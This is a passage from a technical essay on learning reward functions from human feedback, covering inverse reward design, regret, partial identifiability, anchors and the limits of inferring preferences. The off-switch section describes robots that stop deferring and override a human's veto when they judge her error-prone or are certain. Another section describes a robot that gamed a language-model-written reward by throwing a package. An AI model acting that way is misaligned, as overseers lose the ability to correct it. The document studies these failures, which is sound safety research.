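This caution loses reward when the unfamiliar thing is good. Suppose the robot thinks the strange cell on the short route holds gold worth 10 with probability 0.9, and lava costing 10 with probability 0.1. The short route's average return is 6.5, but its worst return is −11.5, so the robot takes the detour. If the cell did hold gold, the robot has given up 11.5 points. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, and expect the better use of the posterior to be asking the designer follow-up questions.

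### The reference point

A worst-case robot's choice also depends on where zero lies on the reward scale. A programmer could count the lava cells the robot crosses, either in total or relative to some standard route. Under any one candidate reward function, moving the zero changes every route's return by the same amount, so each candidate still ranks the routes in the same order, and so does the average. But the amount differs between candidates, and a worst-case robot compares returns across them.

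| Zero point | Route | Return if lava is harmless | Return if lava costs 10 | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steps, no lava | Short | −1.5 | −11.5 | −11.5 |
| No steps, no lava | Detour | −3 | −3 | −3 |
| The short route | Short | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The short route | Detour | −1.5 | +8.5 | −1.5 |

With the second zero point, the cautious robot drives through the lava. When it chooses between two options and one of them sets the zero point, it picks that option unless the other has a higher reward under every candidate reward function.

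Hadfield-Menell's group tried three ways of setting the zero point for reward. Setting it at the robot's starting state makes a very uncertain robot tend to stay where it is. Setting it at the average feature counts from training makes the robot fall back on the kind of behaviour it would have shown in training. The third method subtracts the logarithm of the summed exponentials of all the trajectories' returns under each candidate reward function, which roughly controls for how much reward was available under that candidate. The training average worked best. The group thinks this is because the test maps were so similar to the training map that the robot could usually find a familiar sort of route, and they expect the right choice to vary with the situation.

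### Minimising the largest regret

Another way to avoid an arbitrary zero is to compare each route with the best route under the same candidate reward. The difference is the regret, which doesn't change when the features are shifted. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, propose choosing the option that minimises the largest loss across all rewards consistent with the feedback. In planning, that loss is regret.

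In the lava example, the short route has a regret of 8.5 if lava is harmful, and the detour has a regret of 1.5 if it isn't, so the robot takes the detour. In the gold example, the detour's regret rises to 11.5, so the robot enters the cell. The rule therefore doesn't make the robot avoid everything new. However, it ignores probabilities, so the robot would enter the cell even if it rated gold a million times less likely than lava.

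Lazzati and Metelli illustrated their approach on a problem simpler than planning. A simulated person, Alice, values three kinds of object along a road, and the algorithm has to estimate how much she prefers always steering right to always steering left. The true difference is 0.39. One demonstration and five comparisons leave every value from −0.62 to 1.02 possible. The algorithm returns the midpoint, 0.2, and reports a possible error of up to 0.82. Most existing methods would pick any reward that fits the feedback and treat it as the true one, which could double the worst error to 1.64. Because the range includes negative values, the six pieces of feedback don't establish which direction Alice prefers, and a method that returned a single reward would have hidden this.

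### When a question is worth its cost

Now suppose the robot can ask the designer whether to cross the lava before it chooses a route. If she knows that lava is harmless, she will say yes and the robot will gain 1.5 over the detour. If she knows that it carries a penalty of 10, she will say no and the robot will take the detour. The expected gain over the detour is 0.9 × 1.5 = 1.35 if the robot asks and 0.5 if it crosses without asking, so it should ask as long as doing so reduces its reward by less than 0.85.

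This is a small *assistance game*, in which a human and a robot share one reward function but only the human knows it. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) lists the principles behind such games. The robot's only objective is to satisfy human preferences, it is initially uncertain what they are, and its ultimate source of information about them is human behaviour. In the best-known version, the *off-switch game*, the robot can act, do nothing, or defer to the human, who then either lets it proceed or switches it off. The robot defers because it can learn about its own objective from the human's decision, not because a rule requires it to obey.

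If she gives the wrong answer with probability e, whichever candidate is true, the value of deferring falls to 1.35 − 2.2e. When e is above about 39 percent, the robot does better to cross on its own judgement. A robot that is certain lava is harmless stops deferring if she makes any mistakes, because it expects that her veto would only lose it 1.5 points.

Benavoli and colleagues prove results of this kind for robots that learn a human's utility from her stated preferences. If she is perfectly rational, the robot always remains under her supervision. If her rationality is limited, it remains under her supervision only if it represents its uncertainty about what she wants, which rules out models that output a single best guess. Representing uncertainty is not sufficient, because the robot in the 39 percent threshold case is uncertain and still overrides her.

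The incentive to ask is also weakest when the inference is wrong and nothing signals the error. The meal assistant that put the odds at 40,000 to 1 that a woman dislikes lentils would calculate almost no benefit from asking her, although her answer would be very useful.

Some questions make people look less rational than they are. A person may find two options incomparable, meaning that neither is better but they aren't equally good either. If she has to pick one anyway, she may pick differently the next time. Benavoli and colleagues show that the robot will then see her as less rational, which weakens its reason to defer to her. They conclude that the model of her preferences should allow for incomparable options. The comparisons that companies collect to train language models usually don't, because annotators must choose one answer.

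### Choosing what to ask

A designer has limited time, so how she uses it matters. Ratner and colleagues asked for a separate proxy for each test map, which provides more evidence than a single joint proxy. Participants also found the separate proxies much easier to write (a mean rating of 5.49 against 2.35). The group ran three follow-up studies, with 80 people each, to examine when the approach helps.

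Separate proxies worked best when each map contained three or four of the five terrain types. With all five on every map, the designer has to balance them all, just as she would when writing one reward for all the maps. With only two, the trade-off is simple enough that the joint method works about as well. Separate proxies saved a significant amount of time with five maps but not with three, seven or nine, though regret was lower overall. The robot in these studies planned with the average of the candidate rewards, so it did better because that average was closer to the true reward, not because it was more cautious.

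When the agent built by Mindermann and colleagues asks the designer to choose from a small set of reward functions, it picks the set with the highest expected information about the true reward:

information = H(answer) − average over r of H(answer | r)

H is the entropy, which measures in bits how unpredictable something is. Suppose the flight-buying agent thinks there is a 50% chance that the woman minds an overnight flight as much as paying $3 more, and a 50% chance that she doesn't mind it at all. It could ask her to choose between two reward functions, one that would lead it to buy a $6 overnight flight and one that would lead it to buy an $8 daytime flight that is otherwise the same. With β = 1, she chooses the daytime flight with probability 0.73 if she minds flying overnight and 0.12 if she doesn't. Before she answers, the entropy of her answer is 0.98 bits. If the agent knew her true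 reward, the entropy would be 0.68 bits on average, so her answer carries 0.30 bits of information about whether she minds flying overnight.

A choice between two identical $6 flights would be even harder to predict, with one full bit of uncertainty. But it would be a coin toss under either candidate, so the second term is also one bit and the answer would provide no information. An agent that picked questions only by how unpredictable their answers were would ask this one first.

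Both flights in the useful question are worse than the $7 flight she wanted. Small questions like this can reveal how she ranks the options below her favorite, which ordinary inverse reward design cannot do. When a perfectly rational designer picks once from ten reward functions, the choice has only ten possible outcomes. Asking her to compare the functions two at a time can identify her whole ranking from about 3.6 million possibilities.

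Mindermann's group tested this on choosing among 100 flights with 20 features each, and on a grid with 20 objects to approach or avoid. The agent asked 20 questions per experiment. Large questions did better at first. But after as few as five questions, even randomly chosen small ones led to lower regret than full inverse reward design, and actively chosen ones did better still. A program answered the questions using exactly the value of β that the agent assumed, so the experiments don't show how well people would answer them. In one test, the agent wrongly assumed that the true reward was linear and became confident while its regret stayed high.

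Even a well-chosen question cannot determine the reward weight for lava if the training environment contains no lava. He and Dragan's system, which proposes new environments, can help only if it can put lava in them.

*A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (Shi and Knox, 2026) has the designer start by stating her objectives in plain words instead of choosing weights. She asks why each objective matters until she reaches one that matters for its own sake, so that "avoid traffic" becomes "minimise time". She then chooses measurable outcomes that capture these objectives, and an algorithm finds the weights by having her compare hypothetical results. For a driver who cares only about time and money, the one unknown is what a minute is worth to her. If it is between nothing and €1, the first question might be whether she would pay €5 to save 10 minutes. Her answer halves the range, and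 ten such answers narrow it to about a tenth of a cent. With n outcomes, the number of questions grows in proportion to n·log κ, where κ increases with the number of outcomes and the precision she wants in the weights.

The method assumes every answer is correct. Each question divides the weights that are still possible, so some remain whatever she answers, and no answer can contradict an earlier one. Shi and Knox count this as an advantage, but a mistaken answer permanently rules out her true weights, and later answers can't reveal the mistake. Under the Boltzmann model, a mistaken answer only makes her true weights less probable, and later answers can raise their probability again. The paper presents the procedure and its theory but doesn't test it on people.

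### Rewards written by language models

Inverse reward design and the versions by Ratner's and Mindermann's groups treat a written reward as evidence about the true one. Systems in which a language model writes the reward generally optimize it as written. Eureka, a 2023 system whose approach others followed, trains a policy on each of several candidate rewards, keeps the best reward, and has the language model revise it using statistics from training.

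Those statistics can look good when the behaviour is wrong. *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated humanoid that had to walk up to a package and push it to a target. Under Eureka's reward, it threw the package instead. The paper's system splits the instruction into subtasks, then uses GPT-5 to score each one from videos of the trained robot and rewrite the reward code. When the robot leaned on the package with its torso, the system changed the reward so that moving the package counted only while both hands were touching it. The robot was already delivering the package every time when its behaviour scored only 0.30 out of 1 for matching the instruction, and further revisions raised the score to 0.68.

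Across four humanoid tasks, this system scored 0.70 for matching the instructions, compared with 0.47 for Eureka and 0.25 for the benchmark's hand-written rewards. It completed the tasks slightly less often than Eureka. Another language model, GPT-4.1, assigned the scores from video, so they show that one model rated another's revisions favorably, and are weaker evidence that people would approve.

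*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* compared six such systems under matched training budgets and found the system by Lee's group less consistent on humanoid and care tasks, perhaps because video shows too little of what matters in those tasks. The benchmark also tested 30 separate design choices. Only four clearly helped, and all four were simple, such as summarising the feedback for the language model or keeping the version of a policy that scored highest during training. In one case, a model had been scoring clips in which the camera angle hid the task's outcome, and people discovered this only when they looked at the clips.

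A round of this kind of search already produces most of what inverse reward design needs. The system has trained a policy on every candidate reward to find how the robot would behave under each, which is the part of computing Z that takes the most computation. If a person then picked the best of eight candidates, her choice would be the same kind of evidence as an answer to one of Mindermann's questions, with the seven rejected candidates in the denominator. But the system by Lee's group passes on the winning reward and a summary of its failures, without working out which other true rewards would have led to the same pick.

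## Reward functions that the data cannot tell apart

Some pairs of candidate reward functions give the same probability to each possible answer to every available question. The meal assistant faced such a pair when every low-salt dinner on the menu happened to be cheap too. In other cases the ambiguity comes from the kind of evidence, because a person with either reward function would behave identically in every state of the environment.

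Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out which reward functions the common kinds of feedback leave together. They treat a source of data as a function f, which takes the true reward and returns everything the source could ever reveal, such as the probability of each action in each state. Two reward functions r₁ and r₂ belong to the same class if

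f(r₁) = f(r₂)

Unlimited data narrow the true reward down to a class of reward functions that would all produce the same data, but no further. If the class has more than one member, the true reward is only partially identifiable. A better algorithm doesn't help, because anything it computes from the data would be the same whichever member were the true reward.

Skalse and colleagues also describe the purpose of the inference as a function, g, which takes a reward and returns what the modeller wants from it, such as the best policy in a particular environment. The data are good enough for that purpose if any two rewards that give the same value of f also give the same value of g. An ambiguity that is harmless for one purpose can therefore ruin the inference for another.

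### Changes that can go unnoticed

The members of a class differ by certain changes to the reward function. *Positive scaling* multiplies every reward by the same number c, which has to be greater than zero:

r′(s, a, s′) = c · r(s, a, s′)

Here s is the present state, a the action and s′ the next state.

*Potential shaping* gives each state a number Φ(s), its potential, with zero for states in which the episode is over. It then changes the reward to

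r′(s, a, s′) = r(s, a, s′) + γ·Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

The agent gains a state's potential on entering it and loses that potential on leaving, and with discounting the two cancel exactly. Over a whole trajectory, only the starting state's potential remains, so every trajectory from that state loses the same amount and the best trajectory does not change.

*Redistribution over next states* moves reward between the possible results of an action without changing the average:

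Σ P(s′ | s, a) · r′(s, a, s′) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) · r(s, a, s′)

Suppose a soufflé rises half the time, and a woman values a risen one at 10 and a collapsed one at 0. She will decide to bake exactly as often as someone who values each outcome at 5.

The table shows which of these changes are still possible after unlimited data of each kind, according to the theorems of Skalse and colleagues.

| Evidence | Positive scaling | Potential shaping | Redistribution over next states |
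|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal behaviour | possible | possible | possible |
| Boltzmann-rational behaviour, β known | ruled out | possible | possible |
| Noiseless comparisons of whole trajectories | possible | possible if all starting states have the same potential | possible only if no ranking changes |
| Noisy comparisons of whole trajectories, β known | ruled out | possible if all starting states have the same potential | ruled out |
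| Noisy comparisons of fragments, β known | ruled out | ruled out | ruled out |

None of this evidence constrains the reward for steps that cannot happen in the environment. Comparisons of whole trajectories also do not constrain the reward for steps that no trajectory can reach.

Optimal behaviour leaves the most open, including many changes that have no column in the table. If someone always picks an action worth 1 over another worth 0, the second could just as well be worth 0.99 or −100. In general, r′ stays in the class if there is some way to assign values Ψ to the states such that

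E[ r′(s, a, s′) + γ·Ψ(s′) ] ≤ Ψ(s)

for every state and action, with equality for exactly those actions that were optimal under r. A Boltzmann-rational person gives away more because she sometimes picks the worse action, and how often she does so depends on how much worse it is. This fixes the scale only if the modeller knows β. If β is unknown, doubling all the rewards and halving β changes nothing she does.

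For the same reason, a noisy judge is more informative than a perfect one. How often a noisy judge chooses one menu over another shows how much more she values it, whereas a judge who never errs reveals only which she ranks higher. Skalse and colleagues point out that this advantage depends on the errors following the Boltzmann formula exactly, and on the same pair coming up often enough to measure how often she chooses each menu.

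A ranking of outcomes may not be enough even to choose the best action. Suppose she ranks a risen soufflé above an omelette and an omelette above a collapsed soufflé, and a soufflé has an even chance of rising. If the three are worth 10, 6 and 0 to her, the assistant should suggest the omelette, because the soufflé is worth 5 on average. If they are worth 10, 4 and 0, it should suggest the soufflé. Her ranking is the same in both cases, but the assistant can tell them apart by asking whether she would prefer an omelette or an even chance of a good soufflé.

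### Inverse reward design among the data sources

The evidence in inverse reward design most resembles noisy comparisons, here between the behaviours that the possible proxies would produce in the training environment. If two candidate true rewards differ by the same constant on all of these behaviours, the constant cancels between the numerator and the normaliser Z, so both candidates give every proxy the same probability.

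The missing lava penalty was the simplest case, with a constant of zero. Potential shaping is also undetectable, because it shifts all the scores by the same amount. Redistributing reward over next states is undetectable because the formula uses average feature counts. These last two ambiguities seldom arise in the published versions, because the candidates are mostly weighted sums of a few features, and shaping such a sum generally doesn't produce another one. The ambiguity is removed by the decision to consider only weighted sums, not by the data.

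Here, unlimited data would mean the same designer repeatedly writing proxy rewards for the same map, without limit. A designer normally writes only one, so the posterior also contains many candidate rewards that more proxies would have ruled out.

### The rebuilt path

Potential shaping never changes the best behaviour in the environment where the data came from, but it can change it in other environments. Suppose an agent starts at a fork. Action a gives a reward of 1 and leads to place L, while action b gives 0 and leads to place R. Leaving either place gives no reward and ends the episode. The discount factor is 0.9.

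If R has a potential of 10 and every other state has a potential of zero, action b gives a reward of 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9, and leaving R gives a reward of −10. On the original path, the return is 1 for a and 0 for b under both reward functions. Then somebody rebuilds the path so that b leads to L as well.

| | True reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| Pay for a | 1 | 1 |
| Pay for b | 0 | 9 |
| Pay for leaving L | 0 | 0 |
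| Pay for leaving R | 0 | −10 |
| Return of a, on either path | 1 | 1 |
| Return of b, original path | 0 | 9 − 0.9 × 10 = 0 |
| Return of b, rebuilt path | 0 | 9 |

An agent that had learned the shaped reward would now take b. That reward gives it 9 points for taking b, which it used to lose when it left R. The rebuilt path doesn't pass through R, so the agent now keeps them.

Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, explains that behaviour shows which actions look better than others in the same state, but not how much of an action's appeal is immediate and how much comes from what it leads to. For example, a woman who cooks a large stew every Sunday may dislike cooking but want the lunches, or she may love cooking and care less about the lunches. If a free canteen opens at her office, she will stop cooking in the first case but may carry on in the second.

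Counting the unknowns gives the same result. With 100 states and 4 actions, there are 400 unknown rewards. The choice probabilities in each state must add up to 1, so even knowing them perfectly gives only 300 independent numbers. The missing 100 are the potentials, one per state. Kang, citing earlier work by Magnac and Thesmar and by Cao and others, reports that if the reward depends only on the state and the action, two reward functions produce the same Boltzmann-type behaviour exactly when they differ by potential shaping.

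An extreme member of the class is log π(a | s), the logarithm of the probability that the person chooses action a in state s. Rawat and Rust note that a program that uses this as the reward for a fits any observed behaviour perfectly. Such a reward only restates what the person did, and it treats the future benefits she expected from an action as immediate reward. A perfect fit is therefore no evidence that a program has found what she values.

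### Rewards that depend on the next state

In the fork example, each reward depends on a state and an action. If the reward could also depend on the next state, the shaping term for b would depend on where b led. The reward for b would be 9 when it led to R and 0 when it led to L, and the agent would still choose correctly on the rebuilt path.

But this only moves the problem, because b never led to L in the original environment, so the data can't show what that step is worth. Redistribution is worse because it can do harm even when an action leads to the same places as before, with slightly different probabilities. The woman who values a risen soufflé at 10 and a collapsed one at 0 bakes as often as someone who values a risen one at −495 and a collapsed one at 505, since both average 5 when half of all soufflés rise. If a new oven raises the success rate to 51 percent, the true average rises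 to 5.1, but the average under the other values falls to −5.

Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that wherever the new transition probabilities differ at all from the old ones, a reward that fits the demonstrations perfectly can give an action any average value. The agent's decisions in the new kitchen would therefore depend on its prior rather than on anything it had observed. A sensible prior would give little weight to the possibility that the woman loves collapsed soufflés fifty times as much as she should like good ones. A single comparison between a risen soufflé and a collapsed one would rule that possibility out, which is a reason to ask about results as well as watch decisions.

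### When the ambiguity is harmless

If an agent only needs the best policy for the environment in which it collected the data, it can usually use any reward function in the class. Noiseless rankings are the exception, as the omelette example showed. This is why the distinction Skalse and Abate stress between copying and understanding is so important here. For example, an assistant that always plans the same dinners from the same shop could have the wrong reward function indefinitely and still plan meals as good as it would with the right one.

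Some changes to the environment are harmless too. Suppose a toll of 2 reduces the reward for action a to −1 on the original path. Action b is now better by 1 under both the true and the shaped reward, because the known toll changes both rewards by the same amount. Rawat and Rust cite a result by Kalouptsidi and others (2021) that important classes of prediction about new situations do not depend on how the modeller resolves the ambiguity, though others depend on it heavily. In the fork example, the agent can handle a new toll but not a change in where an action leads.

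The Google Maps study by Barnes and colleagues (2024), which Rawat and Rust report, is a large success in a setting where this ambiguity is harmless. The researchers inferred from past trips how travellers trade off traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery, then used the result to recommend routes to travellers facing much the same choices. Suppose the model had rated every road into some junction as ten minutes better than it was, and every road out as ten minutes worse. The errors would cancel for every route through the junction, and nobody would notice them until engineers built a flyover from one of the incoming roads that bypassed the junction. The improvement in recommended routes is therefore good evidence that the model picks routes people like, but weaker evidence that it has identified their reasons.

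An agent that keeps the whole posterior over reward functions can be misled by differences that wouldn't affect an agent that picks a single reward. Multiplying one candidate by 100 doesn't change the behaviour it recommends, but it makes that candidate dominate the average over candidates. Shaping can likewise shift all the returns under one candidate, which moves its zero point. This is why a robot that planned for the worst case drove through lava. Using regret removes the arbitrary zero point but not the arbitrary scale. If the data leave the scale open, the agent also can't work out whether a question is worth asking, because it doesn't know how the possible loss compares with the value of the person's time.

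### Watching the same person in different environments

On the rebuilt path, both actions lead to L, so what follows is the same and a person's choice between them can depend only on their immediate rewards. If she is Boltzmann-rational with β = 1 and her true reward is the one in the table, she will choose action a 73 percent of the time, whereas under the shaped reward she would almost always choose b. Observing her on both paths can therefore distinguish two reward functions that no amount of data from the original path alone could separate.

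This is the idea behind using several environments, which Skalse and colleagues trace to Amin and colleagues (2017) and Cao and colleagues (2021). According to Rawat and Rust, Cao's group proved that two environments with sufficiently different transition probabilities identify the reward up to a constant. Rolland and colleagues (2022) found that if the transition matrices of the observed environments are linearly independent, the learned reward will work in new environments even when the data don't fully identify it.

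Different discount factors can also distinguish the true reward from the shaped one. On the original path, someone with the shaped reward and a discount factor of 0.5 would take b, because the loss of 10 one step later is discounted to 5, leaving b with a return of 4. Someone with the true reward and the same discount factor would still take a. Rawat and Rust cite a result by Yao and others (2024) that observing experts with different planning horizons can identify both their rewards and their discount factors, although the discount factor may be impossible to recover from one person's ordinary behaviour.

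These methods require evidence that is often unavailable. Rawat and Rust call it a luxury to run experiments that put people in different environments. A company can vary the prices in a shop, but a researcher cannot give a patient a body that responds differently to salt. The person also has to want the same things in both environments and understand how each one works. If a woman walks the rebuilt path without noticing the change, she will choose as she did before, and the agent will misjudge what a and b are worth to her. Comparing people with different horizons assumes that they share a reward, which is plausible for pilots landing the same aeroplane but much less so for people choosing dinner.

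### Anchors

Economists usually have data from only one environment, and they fill in the missing numbers by assuming that, in each state, they know the reward of one action, called the *anchor*. This supplies the one number per state that the choice probabilities leave undetermined.

Suppose a modeller knows that a has reward 1 and that leaving L and leaving R have reward 0, and wants to find the reward for b. She observes that a person with β = 1 takes a with probability 0.731 and b with probability 0.269. The logarithm of the ratio of these probabilities is 1, so the total value of a, including later rewards, is 1 more than that of b. Nothing follows a, so its total value is 1 and the total value of b is 0. Since leaving R has reward 0, b itself must have reward 0, which is correct.

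In longer problems the modeller has to find the value of each state, V(s), before she can subtract what follows. If the anchor pays zero everywhere, Kang shows that

V(s) = γ · E[ V(s′) | s, anchor ] − log π(anchor | s)

This equation contains only the observed probability of the anchor action and the states it leads to, not the unknown reward. It has exactly one solution, V, from which the modeller can calculate the reward of every other action.

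Now suppose she wrongly believes that the reward for leaving R is −10. The same calculation gives b a reward of 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9. She has recovered exactly the shaped reward, which fits the data as well as the true reward but will mislead her when somebody rebuilds the path.

Kang calls the anchor a normalisation rather than a restriction, because it doesn't limit the behaviour that the model can represent. Rawat and Rust call the same assumption "far from innocuous", because a wrong anchor can spoil predictions about new environments. Both are right, because the anchor is a convention in the original environment, like the choice of zero on a thermometer, but becomes a factual claim once the transitions change. That claim cannot be tested with the data.

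Anchors are easiest to defend when money or a clear exit fixes the value. A well-known study of when a bus company replaces its engines uses replacement as the anchor, because the price of a new engine is known. Rawat and Rust also describe a 2026 study of readers of serialised fiction that uses stopping reading as the anchor and sets its value to zero. This let the researchers separate how much readers enjoyed a chapter from how much they wanted to find out what came next, and then predict the effect of moving the paywalls. An anchor is harder to name for the meal assistant, because skipping dinner isn't worth zero to someone hungry and may be worth more than zero to someone fasting.

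Even with a correct anchor, the reward still has to be estimated from data. *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hao, van der Laan and colleagues, 2026) studies an agent that learns from an expert in one environment and has to act in another with different transitions or a different discount factor. Its anchor is somewhat more flexible, since it fixes only the average reward of a chosen mixture of actions in each state. The obvious procedure estimates the reward in the old environment and then plans with it in the new one. Any inconsistency between the values estimated for different states in the old environment then causes a roughly proportional error in the new values. Hao and colleagues instead solve the equations for both environments at once, and prove that this cancels the proportional error. Other errors remain, including those from having few observations of either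 environment. The two procedures converge on the same answer as data accumulate, so a wrong anchor biases both.

### Learning the split between reward and potential

Machine-learning researchers have tried to avoid choosing an anchor by having a program separate the reward from the potential itself. In *adversarial inverse reinforcement learning*, a method that Fu and others published in 2018, a classifier learns to distinguish the expert's steps from those of a policy in training, while the policy learns to fool it. The classifier's score has a fixed form,

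score = g(s) + γ·h(s′) − h(s)

in which g is meant to end up as the true reward and h as the potential. Rawat and Rust describe a striking test with a simulated four-legged ant. When the experimenters disabled two of its legs, an ant trained by a simpler imitation method failed completely. An ant that could retrain on the reward from Fu's method developed a new, crawling gait.

Kang argues that the form of the score doesn't produce this separation by itself. When training succeeds completely, the score equals the logarithm of the expert's choice probabilities, which economists could already estimate from the data. Kang finds that the score can be divided correctly into reward and potential only if the true reward depends on the state alone, every action has one certain result, the states are suitably connected, and training reaches its exact optimum.

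Requiring the reward to depend only on the state would rule out both the shaped reward and the true reward at the fork, because each gives a and b different rewards in the same state. This is a strong assumption for inferring human values, since people often care about how they reach a result, such as whether they walk or drive to work. It suits a running ant better, because the goal there depends mostly on where the ant is.

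### Combining kinds of feedback

Using two kinds of feedback together leaves ambiguity only between rewards that neither can separate. Skalse and colleagues prove that the combination is strictly more informative than either source alone whenever each can separate some pair of rewards that the other can't. They add that most sources leave much the same ambiguities within one environment. For example, unlimited noisy comparisons of whole trajectories reveal everything about the reward that unlimited Boltzmann-rational demonstrations would, so adding the demonstrations would provide no new information.

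The four kinds of feedback that Baur and colleagues combine can all fail to distinguish the same reward functions. In their model, the probability of each demonstrated action depends on how far it falls short of the best action in that state. The probability that a supervisor stops the robot depends on the same shortfalls, accumulated over time. Potential shaping changes none of these shortfalls. Comparisons and ratings depend on the returns of trajectories, and the shaped reward at the fork gives every complete trajectory its true return. An agent could therefore have unlimited feedback of all four kinds from the original path and still not know whether b would be a good choice on the rebuilt one.

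Comparisons of fragments avoid this problem. If a person compares single steps a and b, the true reward predicts that she will usually prefer a, while the shaped one predicts b. In theory, unlimited noisy comparisons of this kind determine the reward for every step except impossible ones. However, she has to judge each step without considering where it leads, and a person asked whether she likes cooking on Sundays may well be thinking of the lunches it leads to.

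Baur and colleagues report that combining types of feedback produced policies that were more robust to slight changes in the environment. This is consistent with the theory, which concerns unlimited data. When data is limited, demonstrations may cover states that the comparisons missed, so combining sources can help a great deal even if unlimited data from each source would leave the same reward functions indistinguishable.

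### How quickly data settle the rest

The classes describe the ambiguity that remains after infinitely many observations, but a real agent also needs to know how quickly it will approach that limit. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) proves that when rewards are weighted sums of features, the squared error in the weights shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of demonstrated trajectories. When actions have deterministic results and the model of the expert is correct, no method can do much better.

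Their measure of error counts each direction in the space of weights according to how sharply the fit to the expert's behaviour worsens when the weights move that way. On a map without lava, changing the weight for lava doesn't affect the fit, so an error in that weight adds nothing to the measured error. The measured error can therefore be tiny even when the weight for lava is completely wrong. For the same reason, the result doesn't require demonstrations that cover every state, although some earlier guarantees did.

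When no weighted sum of the features explains the expert's behaviour, the weights still converge at the 1/n rate, but to the best available fit. That fit may differ from what the expert values, however many demonstrations there are.

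## When human planning is unknown or wrongly modelled

The limits Skalse and colleagues proved apply to a modeller who knows how the person chooses. Usually the modeller must guess this too, and may mistake a habit for a preference, as the meal assistant did with the leftover lentils.

### Planners and rewards

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a person as a pair (p, R). R is her reward function, and p is her *planner*, which turns the reward into behaviour. The planner contains all her rationality, biases and mistakes. Her policy π is then

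π = p(R)

An observer can at best learn a person's policy, π. To find out what the person wants, the observer has to split π into a planner p and a reward function R such that p(R) = π. For any policy, there is a planner that produces it whatever the reward is, so every reward function fits every behaviour under some planner.

Suppose a woman always orders fish. The first row of the table is the split most people would make. The next three rows are what Armstrong and Mindermann call degenerate pairs. The last row reverses the sign of both parts of the first row.

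| Planner | Reward |
|---|---|
| Tries to get what she likes | She likes fish |
| Indifferent: orders fish whatever she likes | Zero for everything |
| Greedy: takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for doing what she in fact does, 0 for anything else |
| Anti-greedy: takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for doing what she in fact does, 0 for anything else |
| Tries to get what she dislikes | She dislikes fish |

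Watching her in other restaurants would not help. New environments can rule out potential-based reward shaping, but each of these planner-reward pairs can match whatever she does in any environment.

An agent that acts on the wrong split can do a lot of damage. Armstrong and Mindermann apply a theorem by Everitt and others, which shows that for any policy π the agent might follow,

max over R of Reg(π, R) ≥ ½ · max over π′ and R of Reg(π′, R)

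where Reg(π, R) is the regret of following π if R is the true reward. Suppose the agent has to press one of two buttons for her, and each is worth between −1 and 1 to her. If it always presses the left one, it could cost her 2, which is the most anyone could lose. Tossing a coin reduces the worst expected loss to 1, and no other rule does better.

### Whether simplicity helps

We can infer nothing about her wishes if her planner could be anything. The usual solution is to prefer simple explanations. Formally, an object's complexity is the length of the shortest program that produces it, called its Kolmogorov complexity. Armstrong and Mindermann argue in two steps that preferring simple explanations doesn't help here.

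They first show that the degenerate pairs are nearly as simple as any pair that fits her policy. Every pair that fits has to generate the policy, so none can be much simpler than the policy itself. A program that already produces the policy needs only a few more instructions to add a reward of zero, or a reward for following the policy.

They then argue that the sensible pair is more complex because it contains information about which of her actions are mistakes and how bad they are. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for various goods. The effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine, and a sensible pair would have to get the size of the effect right for each. People also disagree about what is rational, both between and within cultures, and some change their minds after hearing an argument.

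The second step is a conjecture, weaker than the first. A sensible pair can be complicated and still be the shortest way to produce her behaviour. If her behaviour comes from what she wants and how she thinks, the shortest program for it may well contain both. The degenerate pairs would then be slightly longer, because they would need that program plus a few instructions. Physics also has degenerate explanations, such as a "law" that lists every event, but few people conclude that physicists should stop preferring simple laws. But the shortest program for her behaviour may not divide into a planner and a reward. Somebody would then have to decide which parts an assistant should serve and which it should compensate for.

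The sign-reversed pair is harder to dismiss, because it differs from the sensible pair by only two minus signs, however complicated the person is. How much a simplicity prior penalises those minus signs depends on the programming language, so the penalty is a poor reason to conclude that she likes fish. Under the standard prior, each extra bit halves the probability, so if the minus signs take 10 bits, the sensible pair is about 1,000 times as likely. Another language could remove that margin, because program lengths in any two languages differ by at most a constant, but the constant can be arbitrarily large. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that somebody could design a language in which the sensible pair is the single character 0. They restrict their results to "reasonable" languages, in which operations such as reversing a sign are short, but what makes a language reasonable is an open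 problem.

Armstrong and Mindermann also consider counting a program's running time as well as its length. This doesn't rule out the indifferent planner, because it takes about as long to run as the policy itself.

### Normative assumptions

"Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents" concludes that the observer needs *normative assumptions*, which are assumptions about the reward or the planner that nobody could deduce from observation. Examples are the Boltzmann formula and the assumption that people mostly try to get what they like.

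In their example, Alice is playing poker against Bob. She holds a full house, and the only hand that could beat her is four tens. Bob is unlikely to have it, but he has been betting very confidently. Alice calls. Perhaps she wants the money and has calculated from the cards that she will probably win. Or perhaps she is in love with Bob, thinks from his manner that he has the tens, and wants to flatter him by letting him win a large pot. These two rewards are exact opposites in this situation, but either one explains the call when combined with the matching belief about Bob's hand.

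If Alice were a program, an observer could read her code to see whether it estimates her chances of winning from the cards and calls when they are good, or estimates them from Bob's behaviour and calls when they are bad. The observer would still have to assume that a variable named "probability of winning" represents that probability. With a human Alice, the observer could also wait for a game in which she knows Bob's hand. Most people would find her choice in that game convincing evidence of what she wants, but only because they already assume that someone who knows the hand will act to get what she wants.

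One way to supply assumptions is to specify a few biases that people may have. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016) did this, using Bayes' rule to infer people's preferences together with biases such as short-sighted planning and hyperbolic discounting (giving extra weight to the immediate future). Others have added attitudes to risk and planning in stages.

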